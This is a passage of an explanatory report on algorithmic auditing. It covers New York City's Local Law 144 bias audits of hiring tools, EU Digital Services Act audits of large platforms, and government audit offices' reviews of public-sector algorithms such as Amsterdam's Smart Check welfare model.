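The scoring rate can hide a large gap between groups, because employers rarely use the median score as their cutoff. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 520 people from group A and 480 from group B score above the median. The published impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 140 are from group A and 60 from group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43. The audit would be accurate and comply with the law, but it would measure a cutoff that the employer doesn't use.

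Auditors also calculated the impact ratio in different ways. The rule requires them to divide each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio did, because the auditor had divided by a different group's rate. An auditor might sensibly do this to avoid comparing everyone with a tiny group that has an unusually high rate, but it can change the result. If the most selected group has a rate of 50% and group B has a rate of 37%, group B's ratio is 0.74. If the auditor instead compares group B with a group selected at 45%, the ratio is 0.82.

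### Problems with the data

About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but it was often impossible to tell which companies the records came from. The rule lets an employer rely on an audit of several companies' pooled data as long as the employer has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. It sets no minimum contribution, so an employer that supplied 500 of 50,000 records could publish an audit in which 99% of the evidence came from other companies, with different jobs and thresholds. Pooling can also make opposite gaps cancel out, as an earlier example showed.

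Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had each posted audits of HireVue's tools that seemed to come from the same underlying analyses. If so, the rule may well have allowed it. But a JetBlue applicant who reads the audit on the company's website would naturally assume that the figures are about people who applied to JetBlue.

Another 16% of the reports used test data, and for the remaining 9% the researchers couldn't identify the type of data. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a standard random number function. With enough random scores, about half of every group will be above the median, so every impact ratio will be close to 1 regardless of how the tool treats real people. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

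In 83% of the audits, data on race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for well over half. These gaps are why the true values of many published ratios could be below 0.8.

Repeating the audits each year provided less new information than it should have. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some employers may have stopped using the tool and so didn't need another audit. A few of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 reports. The reports generally didn't identify the version of the tool, so a reader couldn't tell whether a change in the impact ratio came from a new model or from different applicants.

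Even so, some companies made strong claims about their results. A dashboard for one tool marked every result green, for "clear", though the audit had used only test data. One audit firm declared that tools "passed" even though the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm failed a tool. These verdicts rested on the auditors' own standards because the law sets none.

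### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mostly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's helpline, with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts Local Law 144 audits and so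 stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

Hoodline (2026) reports that DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools during the period. Lost phone calls can explain only part of this. If real callers got through as often as the test callers, two complaints would mean that about eight people had tried, still very few in a city of more than eight million. A more basic problem is that applicants often don't know that a tool has scored them. The notice is supposed to tell them, but an employer that ignores the law won't send one, so complaints are least likely about the employers that do the least to comply.

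The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's check of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, where DCWP had found one problem. According to Timko and Schmidt, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. DCWP staff had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

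The 17 potential violations don't necessarily involve 17 companies, and a full investigation might find that some were lawful. DCWP said it might review some of them but didn't agree to investigate them all. Still, a few borderline judgements can't explain the difference between one and 17. The check also couldn't have found the most serious offenders, employers that had published nothing, because DCWP took the 32 companies from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits.

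Sources disagree about whether DCWP had the power to enforce the law proactively. *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace* (2025) says that the agency has no authority to start investigations, and Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no proactive powers. The Comptroller's office concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. The Comptroller's view seems more likely to be right. DCWP defended its reliance on complaints by citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread violations, and it would presumably have said so if it had lacked the legal power to do more.

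In June 2025, DCWP's commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described the agency's approach as "education-first".

DCWP fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer review of audits, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. These refusals leave the biggest gap in enforcement, because better handling of complaints doesn't help with violations that nobody reports.

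### What has changed in 2026

DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In a speech in the autumn, he set out a strategy for AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws (The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*). WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

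A New York City Council bill introduced in May would create an office to take complaints about unlawful uses of AI and recommend enforcement, Hoodline reports. The council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithms affect employees.

These changes affect capacity and intentions, and it isn't yet clear whether they will lead to penalties under Local Law 144. Levine's agency also has many other priorities, including personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. A case against an employer that had published no audit would be an early sign of a real change in enforcement.

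The published ratios may also become more useful in court. New York State has amended its Human Rights Law to expressly recognise disparate impact claims, while the federal government has been moving away from them (JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*). The amendment mostly confirms existing law, since state courts already allowed such claims, but it gives employers another reason to worry about publishing a low ratio.

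### Was the law a failure?

Defenders of Local Law 144, which critics have called "a toothless flop", can point out that hardly anyone outside the industry had seen selection rates for commercial hiring tools by race and sex before the law took effect. Anyone can now download and check a dataset of 116 audits. Researchers discovered the random test data and the shared results only because companies had to publish something. Wright and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, credit the law with increasing public information about hiring tools and creating a market for auditors. Some of those auditors have since proposed improvements to the law.

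There is a good case for the public record, but it can't show whether discrimination in hiring has gone up or down, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't determine whether the law reduces discrimination, increases it, or makes it harder to monitor.

The claim about a new profession is weaker. The city now has firms with experience collecting the data and producing the reports, and a stricter law could use them. But nobody was reliably checking their work, and the market doesn't reward firms for doing the job properly if customers are satisfied with an audit of random numbers.

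### What would fix it

The law's problems have separate causes, so they need separate repairs. Most of those below come from the ten recommendations by Gerchick and colleagues.

| Fault | Possible repair |
|---|---|
| Metric: the median stands in for the real threshold | Report gaps across the whole range of scores, including at the thresholds employers use |
| Data: pooled, invented or incomplete records | Explain where the records came from, and report results for people whose race or sex is unknown |
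| Scope: employers decide whether the law covers them | Require employers to declare the tools they consider exempt, and why |
| Enforcement: nobody knows who should have published | Register each audit with the agency before using the tool, and penalise missing ones |

Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a permanent public archive in a standard format, with a version number for each tool. They recommend that auditors cover more groups, get deeper access to the tools and follow published guidelines when declaring a result. They do not propose that employers declare the tools they consider exempt, but a register of audits would be incomplete without those declarations because employers would never register such tools.

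DCWP could make several of these fixes itself, because the median, the conditions for pooling data and the narrow definition of "substantially assist or replace" are in the agency's rule, not in the law the council passed. The agency could also require audits to include a minimum share of the employer's own records when the employer has enough of them. This would stop an employer with thousands of applicants from publishing an audit based mostly on other employers' data.

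Adding a passing score, the most obvious thing missing from the law, could make matters worse if the city doesn't narrow the exemption first. Suppose the city banned tools with an impact ratio below 0.8, and an employer's tool had a ratio of 0.7. The employer could improve the tool or stop using it, but it could also tell recruiters to give the tool's score slightly less weight than experience, declare the tool exempt and take the audit off its website six months later. As long as employers can do that, a passing score would mainly remove low ratios from the public record.

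## What have audits of large online platforms in the EU shown?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires broader audits than New York's law, which requires only one kind of number. DSA auditors must assess whether an online platform has met all its duties under the Act, from answering complaints on time to limiting the harm it does to elections. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round of audits. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT (as a search engine) to its list of very large services in August 2026, so OpenAI will have to commission these audits too (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

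### The yearly cycle

Each cycle starts with the platform's own assessment. Article 34 requires it to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" its service creates in the EU. The Act lists four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and free expression
- harm to elections, public debate and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, children and people's well-being

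The platform must consider how its recommender system (the software that picks what each user sees), moderation, advertising and use of data affect these risks. It must also assess the risks again before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 then requires the platform to take reasonable measures against the risks.

Under Article 37, a hired auditor checks the platform's compliance with these two articles and the Act's other duties. The auditor's conclusion on each duty is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who lacks evidence can decline to give a conclusion, which auditors call a disclaimer of opinion.

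If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend improvements. The platform then has a month to respond with an "audit implementation report". It may reject a recommendation, but must explain why and describe anything it has done instead. The public can read the risk assessment, the audit and the response, except for confidential passages.

### What the rules require of auditors

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for the audits. Auditors must state their criteria and their materiality threshold, which is how large an error must be to affect the conclusion. Their evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable.

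An auditor can check a company's controls or its results. For example, a company might have a manager search for unanswered complaints every day. To check this control, the auditor would confirm that the manager does the search. To check results, the auditor would take 200 complaints and measure how long the company took to answer each one. The regulation requires auditors to analyse both controls and results and, if they still have reasonable doubts, to run tests, including tests of algorithms. When auditors use a sample, they must choose its size and method to minimise the risk of missing a violation, "without interference by the audited provider".

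The regulation prescribes no particular measure of systemic risk and no minimum amount of evidence. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Checkbox* that this leaves auditors a lot of discretion, but they also warn that rigid standards might not suit such different platforms.

### What the auditors concluded

Platforms published the first 19 audit reports in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, had produced 17 of them, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

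KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the most complete count of the results, reports that 84% of overall opinions were negative in the first round (16 of 19) and 83% in the second (19 of 23). In the second round, the pornography site Stripchat received a positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion from their auditor.

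These overall opinions reveal little, because failing one duty is enough for a negative opinion. If a platform had 100 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would have a 0.2% chance of passing them all. Auditors also responded inconsistently to open Commission investigations. In the second round, X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any single duty but still gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion for the same reason.

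The conclusions on individual obligations are more informative. Between the two rounds, the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG calls this steady improvement, but it is one of the auditors, and its percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Its counting method can also exaggerate changes. Wikipedia went from having no negative conclusions to having the highest share of them of any platform, but its auditor gave one conclusion per article of the Act, and KPMG counted it once for every obligation in the article, so a single negative conclusion on complaint handling, which has six parts, would count as six.

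| Duty (second round) | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people what happened to content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Explain how the recommender system works | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer recommendations not based on profiling | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Keep minors safe | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
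| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The table doesn't show that platforms are better at managing systemic risks than at answering people who report illegal posts, because the two are not equally easy to check. An auditor can look up a report and see whether the platform replied and explained how to appeal, but has no comparable way to check whether a platform has done enough to protect public debate. The good results for recommender systems are for two duties that concern what platforms tell users and which options they offer, not what the systems recommend.

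### Duties the auditors skipped

In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including the protection of minors and most of the duties on systemic risk. It explained that the Commission was investigating Facebook and might have evidence EY hadn't seen. EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to an industry group, the European Contact Group, which advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Albert suspects that the firms are worried about liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

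Holznagel (2025) argues in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that nothing in Article 37 allows these gaps. EY wrote that the company had cooperated fully. It would be more useful for an auditor to report what it found, and add that the Commission might know more, than to say nothing about the duties a regulator has most reason to worry about. AliExpress's auditor also declined to give a conclusion on systemic risk in the first round, and the Commission has since fined the company €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

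FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, did give conclusions on duties under investigation, and some were negative. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but didn't produce it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for treating this policy only as a safeguard, because leaving the posts up could also create risk.

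X rejected the recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating.

### Criteria written by the platform

Critics say that even when auditors did reach a conclusion, they mostly measured platforms against the platforms' own standards. For example, the Act requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner, which Facebook defines as within 72 hours. If Facebook took 70 hours to handle every complaint, it would meet its own standard but would always miss a 48-hour limit.

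Holznagel found that EY's criteria for Facebook consisted of the wording of the Act and, where there was one, "management's definition" of its terms. Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. The reports did make the definitions public. For example, Facebook considers someone to have "frequently" posted clearly illegal content after seven violations in a year, and the penalty starts with a 24-hour block.

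The problem is worse for systemic risk, because the platform also writes the assessment that the auditor examines. Suppose a platform rates the chance of election disinformation at 2 out of 5. An auditor can confirm that the platform has a scoring method, that a manager approved the score and that a safeguard is listed for the risk, without asking whether the score should have been 4. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly limited themselves to such checks. At least three recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, rather than saying that a particular feature should have had one.

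Several auditors also stated that they gave no opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms. EY's reason was that algorithms may not work consistently or may contain bias. Holznagel sees those risks as a reason to test the algorithms.

The delegated regulation is partly responsible, because it makes it easy for auditors to concentrate on procedure. It requires them to analyse whether a platform's safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which takes more than checking paperwork, but most of its detailed instructions are about how the platform carried out its assessment.

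Solarova and colleagues compared how the first-round auditors of four platforms checked the same three duties.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change their recommendations | Compared the recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the option was available and easy to reach | Couldn't confirm that the options worked all year |
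| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, without a figure | Accepted the age that users stated | Left the platform's ability to determine age unexamined |
| Don't target advertising using sensitive data | Checked that advertisers couldn't select sensitive categories | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | Tested whether the system blocked banned keywords |

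Readers cannot compare YouTube with Facebook on this evidence, even though the same firm audited both and the Commission wanted the reports to offer "a comparative basis for public scrutiny". An audit that accepts users' stated ages also misses children who say they are adults. If 300 of 1,000 children do so, the platform can show all 300 personalised advertising and still pass.

Solarova and colleagues add that auditors who admitted the limits of their tests tended to reach negative conclusions, while unsupported claims led to positive ones. But only TikTok's auditor admitted such limits, and one report can't establish a pattern. The researchers also saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may contain some of the missing figures.

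### How the sample decides the finding

An auditor testing a recommender system has to choose which posts or users to examine. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes samples of content taken before the platform moderates it, which show what people try to post, from samples taken afterwards, which show what users can see.

Suppose people upload a million posts in a week, 10,000 of them illegal. The platform removes 8,000 of the illegal posts and 4,000 lawful ones. The recommender system then shows each remaining illegal post 20 times as often as a lawful one, perhaps because shocking posts get more reactions.

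| What the auditor samples at random | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Posts before moderation | 1% are illegal |
| Posts after moderation | 0.2% are illegal |
| Posts the platform removed | A third were lawful |
| Views of the remaining posts | 3.9% are views of illegal posts |

All four findings are correct, but an auditor who samples only the remaining posts would miss the wrongful removals and the recommender system's effect. Only the view sample reflects how often the system shows each post.

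The choice of users matters just as much. Suppose videos promoting extreme diets make up 0.5% of most people's recommendations but 30% for the one user in 200 who has lingered on such videos before. A random sample of 400 users would include about two of these people, and there is a 13% chance that it would include none. The auditor would probably report an average of around 0.65%. An auditor who recruited 400 people who had lingered on such videos would report 30%. An audit of health risks needs both samples, the random one to estimate the average for all users and the targeted one to estimate the harm to the people most at risk.

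Researchers outside the platform often use convenience samples, which are whatever data are easiest to collect, such as posts with a certain hashtag. Sekwenz and colleagues warn that these samples can miss parts of a conversation, and that public data leave out banned accounts. A hired auditor has a right to the platform's internal data, and so has less excuse for relying on convenience samples.

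A large number can be hard to interpret without a suitable sample. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that it's unclear whether this was all the AI-generated content on the platform. An auditor could check this by drawing 1,000 unlabelled videos at random and counting how many were AI-generated, though identifying them reliably would be difficult.

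### Testing with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also run accounts that behave like users and record what the platform shows them. They cite a study that used this kind of evidence to check TikTok's explanations of its recommendations. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who only confirmed that each video had an explanation would have missed these false explanations.

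To test the ban on profiling minors for advertising, an auditor would create two sets of accounts that differ only in age, 14 to 17 and 18 to 25. The auditor gives each account an interest, such as gaming or fitness, and builds up its history by searching for videos on that topic. The auditor then runs the accounts for up to an hour a day for, say, 20 days and counts the advertisements that match their interests. If the minors' accounts don't receive significantly fewer matching advertisements than the adults' accounts, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

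Comparing minors with adults in that last step could give the wrong result. With few accounts, a platform that obeys the law could fail because the difference wasn't statistically significant. Suppose instead that 10% of advertisements would match an account's interest by chance, but 40% match for adults and 20% for minors. A platform that breaks the law could then pass because minors see far fewer matching advertisements than adults, even though they see twice as many as chance would produce. It would be better to compare minors who like gaming with minors who like fitness, and check whether each group sees more advertising for its own interest. The auditor would also have to rule out advertisements chosen to suit the video on screen, which need no profile of the viewer.

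Simulated users can't replace the whole audit, because they can't show whether a platform has a competent compliance team. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users are costly to build, behave less naturally than people and often produce results that other researchers can't replicate. But they can run for months, while the auditors' usual checks cover only a single moment.

### Can guidance make the criteria stricter?

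Defenders of open criteria can point out that no single number could cover harms as varied as counterfeit toys, election disinformation and videos that encourage eating disorders. New harms also appear faster than legislators can amend a law. In the 2026 reports, Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks, and Google added people's use of AI to think about suicide, and neither company had to wait for a change in the Act to do so.

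Guidance can make a vague duty more precise. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, under which asking users their age isn't enough and high-risk content requires age verification. The guidelines aren't binding, but Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now measure themselves against them. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that argument and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors. FTI had reached the same conclusion a year earlier, so the guidelines may not have been decisive, but they make it harder for an auditor to accept a platform's own definition of the duty. Some of the 2026 reports haven't been published, so it's too early to say how many auditors have become stricter.

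Holznagel thinks auditors should interpret the Act themselves rather than wait for guidance, even if they sometimes disagree with each other, because competing interpretations can help everyone work out what the law requires. That would be better than adopting the client's definitions, provided the auditors explain their reasoning.

Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Click, Branch, Audit*, offer a more structured method for risks to fundamental rights. Their toolkit is a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a platform exposes gay politicians to abuse during an election campaign. The auditor would:

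1. confirm that the Act applies, and describe the setting
2. pick the part of the platform to examine, such as the ranking of replies, and identify who is affected
3. decide which right is at stake, whether the ranking interferes with it and whether the platform can justify that
4. rate how serious, widespread, lasting and reversible the harm is, including effects on well-being and income
5. record the answers in a report

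The toolkit also requires the auditor to set an explicit threshold for each category of risk. A regulator who disagreed with the conclusion could find the step where the disagreement began, which is hard to do with the published audits. But two auditors could still choose different thresholds and reach opposite conclusions. The researchers developed the toolkit in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts, using two fictional users, so it has not yet been shown to work in a real audit.

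### One exact number or a wide duty

A DSA auditor is free to investigate any serious harm, but readers usually can't recalculate a "positive" conclusion on Article 34. New York's Local Law 144 sets a formula exact enough that outsiders could spot auditors dividing by the wrong group's rate, but it requires no figures on age or disability, so an audit can ignore both.

The Commission could combine the two approaches by requiring some standard measurements while leaving the list of risks open. For example, it could require every social media audit to report the share of views that go to illegal posts and the share of removals that were mistaken, broken down by language, with the sampling method and margin of error. Auditors would still investigate other risks and judge whether the platform had done enough. Holznagel notes that the Commission can support voluntary auditing standards or revise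 the delegated regulation, so it wouldn't need a new law.

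## What do public audit offices find in government systems?

Public audit offices check how governments spend money and whether their policies work. The law gives them access to agencies' records, and an agency can't drop an auditor whose findings it dislikes. *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024), for instance, describes the Netherlands Court of Audit as an independent council of state with "unique and special powers to audit". Several of these offices have examined the software that governments use to award benefits, direct police patrols and monitor prisoners. Their reports seldom prove that a system discriminates, but more often show that the agency using it never checked for discrimination.

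### Working through a system

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote joint guidance on auditing machine learning in 2020 and updated it in 2023. It includes a white paper on the risks and a catalogue of audit questions. The Norwegian office, Riksrevisjonen, combined these questions with a Dutch framework to make its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, which it applied to four AI systems.

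Suppose an auditor uses this guidance on a welfare office's model that flags benefit applications for investigation.

| Subject | Question for the welfare office | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What should the model achieve, and who is responsible for it? | Written goals and a named owner |
| Data | Do the training records resemble the people who apply now? | The records, and the legal basis for using them |
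| Model | Why this model and not a simpler one? | Design notes and results from alternatives |
| Performance | Does the model meet its goals in use? | Outcomes of past investigations |
| Fairness | Does it wrongly flag some groups more often? | Errors for each group |
| Security | Who can change the model or its data? | Access lists and logs of changes |
| Human use | Can staff overrule it, and can applicants contest the result? | Instructions to staff and records of appeals |

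Beckstrom points out in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that the first question takes no technical knowledge. It still often exposes a problem. The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* warns that a model's builders almost never own it within the decision process, and that the owners may not explain their needs to the builders. The model can then make routine work slower and more expensive. If the welfare office only asked for a tool to "reduce fraud", the developers may have maximised the number of wrong claims it catches without considering how many honest people it sends to an investigator.

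The auditor checks whether the developers tested the model on the same records they trained it on. A model can partly memorise its training records, so this test overstates how well it will work on new applications. The auditor can also have someone train a simpler model for comparison. If a formula with five inputs finds as many wrong claims as a model with 300 inputs, the welfare office has little reason to use a model its staff can't explain.

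To assess fairness, Riksrevisjonen compares the errors in each group, for example how many women the system wrongly selects for a check compared with men. It doesn't accept the absence of data on sex or ethnicity as proof that a system is fair, since other inputs can stand in for them. Like testing pairs of CVs, changing only the applicant's sex and running the model again misses the effect of inputs that correlate with sex, such as the type of vocational training.

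Riksrevisjonen rates the answer to each question as low, medium or high, counts these as 0, 0.5 and 1, and averages them for each principle. It calls the result an "activity level" because some systems don't need a high rating on every question. An agency that scored high on five of the six equal treatment questions, but low on whether the system discriminates, would still get 83%. Readers should therefore look at the separate answers before the percentage.

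Much of this work is reading documents and interviewing staff, but an auditor who wants to rerun the model needs to know the common programming languages and something about cloud computing. The five offices have worked with Brazil's audit office on a newer catalogue, the National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool*, which also covers changes to a system and monitoring while it is in use.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

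The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three of the nine met all the Court's basic requirements. The Court drew up these requirements in 2021, after consulting government organisations, because the government had none. They apply to simple rule-based systems as well as to machine learning (*Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*). One of the nine helped send traffic fines to the right address. Another automatically approved housing benefit applications that met all the conditions and passed the rest to an official.

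The other six algorithms fell short in different ways. The National Office for Identity Data used an algorithm to judge the quality of passport photographs. It had outsourced the algorithm's development and management without agreeing who was responsible for what, and it couldn't independently verify that the judgements were correct. If the algorithm rejected more photographs of people with darker skin, the office might not have known. The police did not check for bias in their Criminality Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when incidents are likely. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

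The Court deliberately picked systems with a high risk or a large effect on people, so these results don't mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms fail. It found that the organisations had no evidence on whether the passport algorithm or the police system treated anyone unfairly, but it did not show that either system did. An outside investigator with black-box access could not have established that this evidence was missing.

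The Court also warned that switching an algorithm off is not always safer. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### A police algorithm with no record of its results

In May 2026 the Court published an audit of iTrechter, a system that Dutch police use to search data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. The police write profiles of suspicious behaviour, and the system reports a "hit" when a vehicle matches one. Officers then decide whether to follow it up, and a single hit isn't enough for them to use their police powers. The Court examined how one team uses the system on motorways and other main routes.

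The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026) concludes that the police fully or partly control most of the 48 risks it covers. A public prosecutor must approve each profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had not carried out the data protection assessment that the law requires for processing on this scale. They had also planned for five years to replace the ageing software but had not done so.

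The most serious gap for an auditor is that the police don't track what happens after this team's hits. Suppose the system produces 1,000 hits in a month, and officers stop 50 vehicles and find evidence of a crime in ten. One stop in five was justified. If the police recorded each stop, an auditor could calculate that share for different groups of drivers. Without those records, nobody can say how many hits officers followed up, how many led to anything, or how many innocent people they stopped.

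The Court warned that the profiles could lead officers to check some groups too often, because people in those groups often behave in the way a profile describes for innocent reasons. The police adjust a profile when they notice this, but they are less likely to notice it if they don't record the outcomes. Members of parliament asked the Court about this in June. The Court answered in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) that the police reduce the risk of direct discrimination by justifying the characteristics they use with objective information, but have taken no measures against indirect discrimination. The police hadn't explicitly justified the need for the personal data in about half of the profiles the Court examined.

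The Court had a similar difficulty with customs checks on strategic goods passing through the Netherlands. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026) calls for improvements to the algorithm Customs uses for these checks. It also states that nobody can properly establish how far the checks prevent unwanted use of the goods abroad.

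### Missing tests in New York

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of AI in four state agencies in April 2025. It covered January 2019 to November 2024 and examined the agencies responsible for older people, prisons, motor vehicles and transportation. According to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*, none of the four had periodically checked that its AI was accurate and free of bias. They also had no procedures of their own for making sure that the data were reliable.

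The prison department used AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls. Its contract with the vendor had no terms on reducing bias, although a false alarm could lead to further investigation of a prisoner. The motor vehicles department had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, but the state's technology office thought the AI policy applied to it. The policy was eight pages long and had two sentences on managing bias.

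Auditors can prove a lack of testing more easily than they can prove bias. But this finding is limited, since the phone monitoring might be accurate even though nobody had measured it. The Comptroller could at least establish that the state had no basis for claiming it was accurate.

A similar audit of New York City in 2023 covered its police, schools, buildings and children's services departments and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI. In a follow-up on August 27, 2026, the Comptroller reported that the city had only partly implemented each of the three earlier recommendations. The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and set up a steering committee. But Smart Cities Dive reports that the city's technology office still hadn't completed requirements for approving AI tools, procedures for data quality, or arrangements to monitor accuracy and bias. Because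 risk assessments were partly voluntary, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), an agency that suspected its tool would do badly could avoid assessing it.

Audit offices can also judge a system's output. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* examined MyCity, the city's online services portal, and concluded that its chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. By then the city had spent $100 million on MyCity as a whole.

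### How Amsterdam tested its own fraud model

Amsterdam tested a system in use, which the New York agencies had not done. The city ran the tests itself, rather than an audit office, and the results show what an agency can learn this way.

The city wanted a fairer and more accurate way to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Its model, Smart Check, gave each application a risk score using municipal records such as address, family, income, assets and earlier claims (Max Planck Society, *Automatically disadvantaged?*). Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city for nearly two years, was shocked by the plan to score every application (Braun, Geiger and Guo, *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*).

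The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that people can see how much each input contributes. When they tested it on past data, they found a bias against migrants and men. They corrected this by reweighting the training data, so that some records counted more than others when the model learned.

The city then tried the corrected model on real applications from April to July 2023. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points to label each application as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the result. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post, reports that bias reappeared during the trial in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women. The city abandoned the project.

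The earlier tests could not have shown this because they used past cases, while the pilot used current applicants. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30% of honest applicants from group A in the old records and 20% from group B. The developers reweight the data until both rates are 25%. But the old records may include honest people from group A mainly when their applications had looked odd. Ordinary applicants from group A look less suspicious, so in live use the model might wrongly flag only 15% of them but still 25% of group B. The correction would then have created a gap that disadvantages group B. This is one possible explanation for the Amsterdam result. Chance may also have played a part, since a pilot of a few months includes few people from some groups.

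Being able to read the model didn't prevent the problem. The contribution of each input shows why one application got a high score, but not how often the model will be wrong about next month's applicants. A live test also has the same limitation as the IRS's ordinary tax examinations. If a city investigates only flagged applications, it can't tell which wrongful claims the model missed unless it also checks some of the others at random.

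### Finding the systems in the first place

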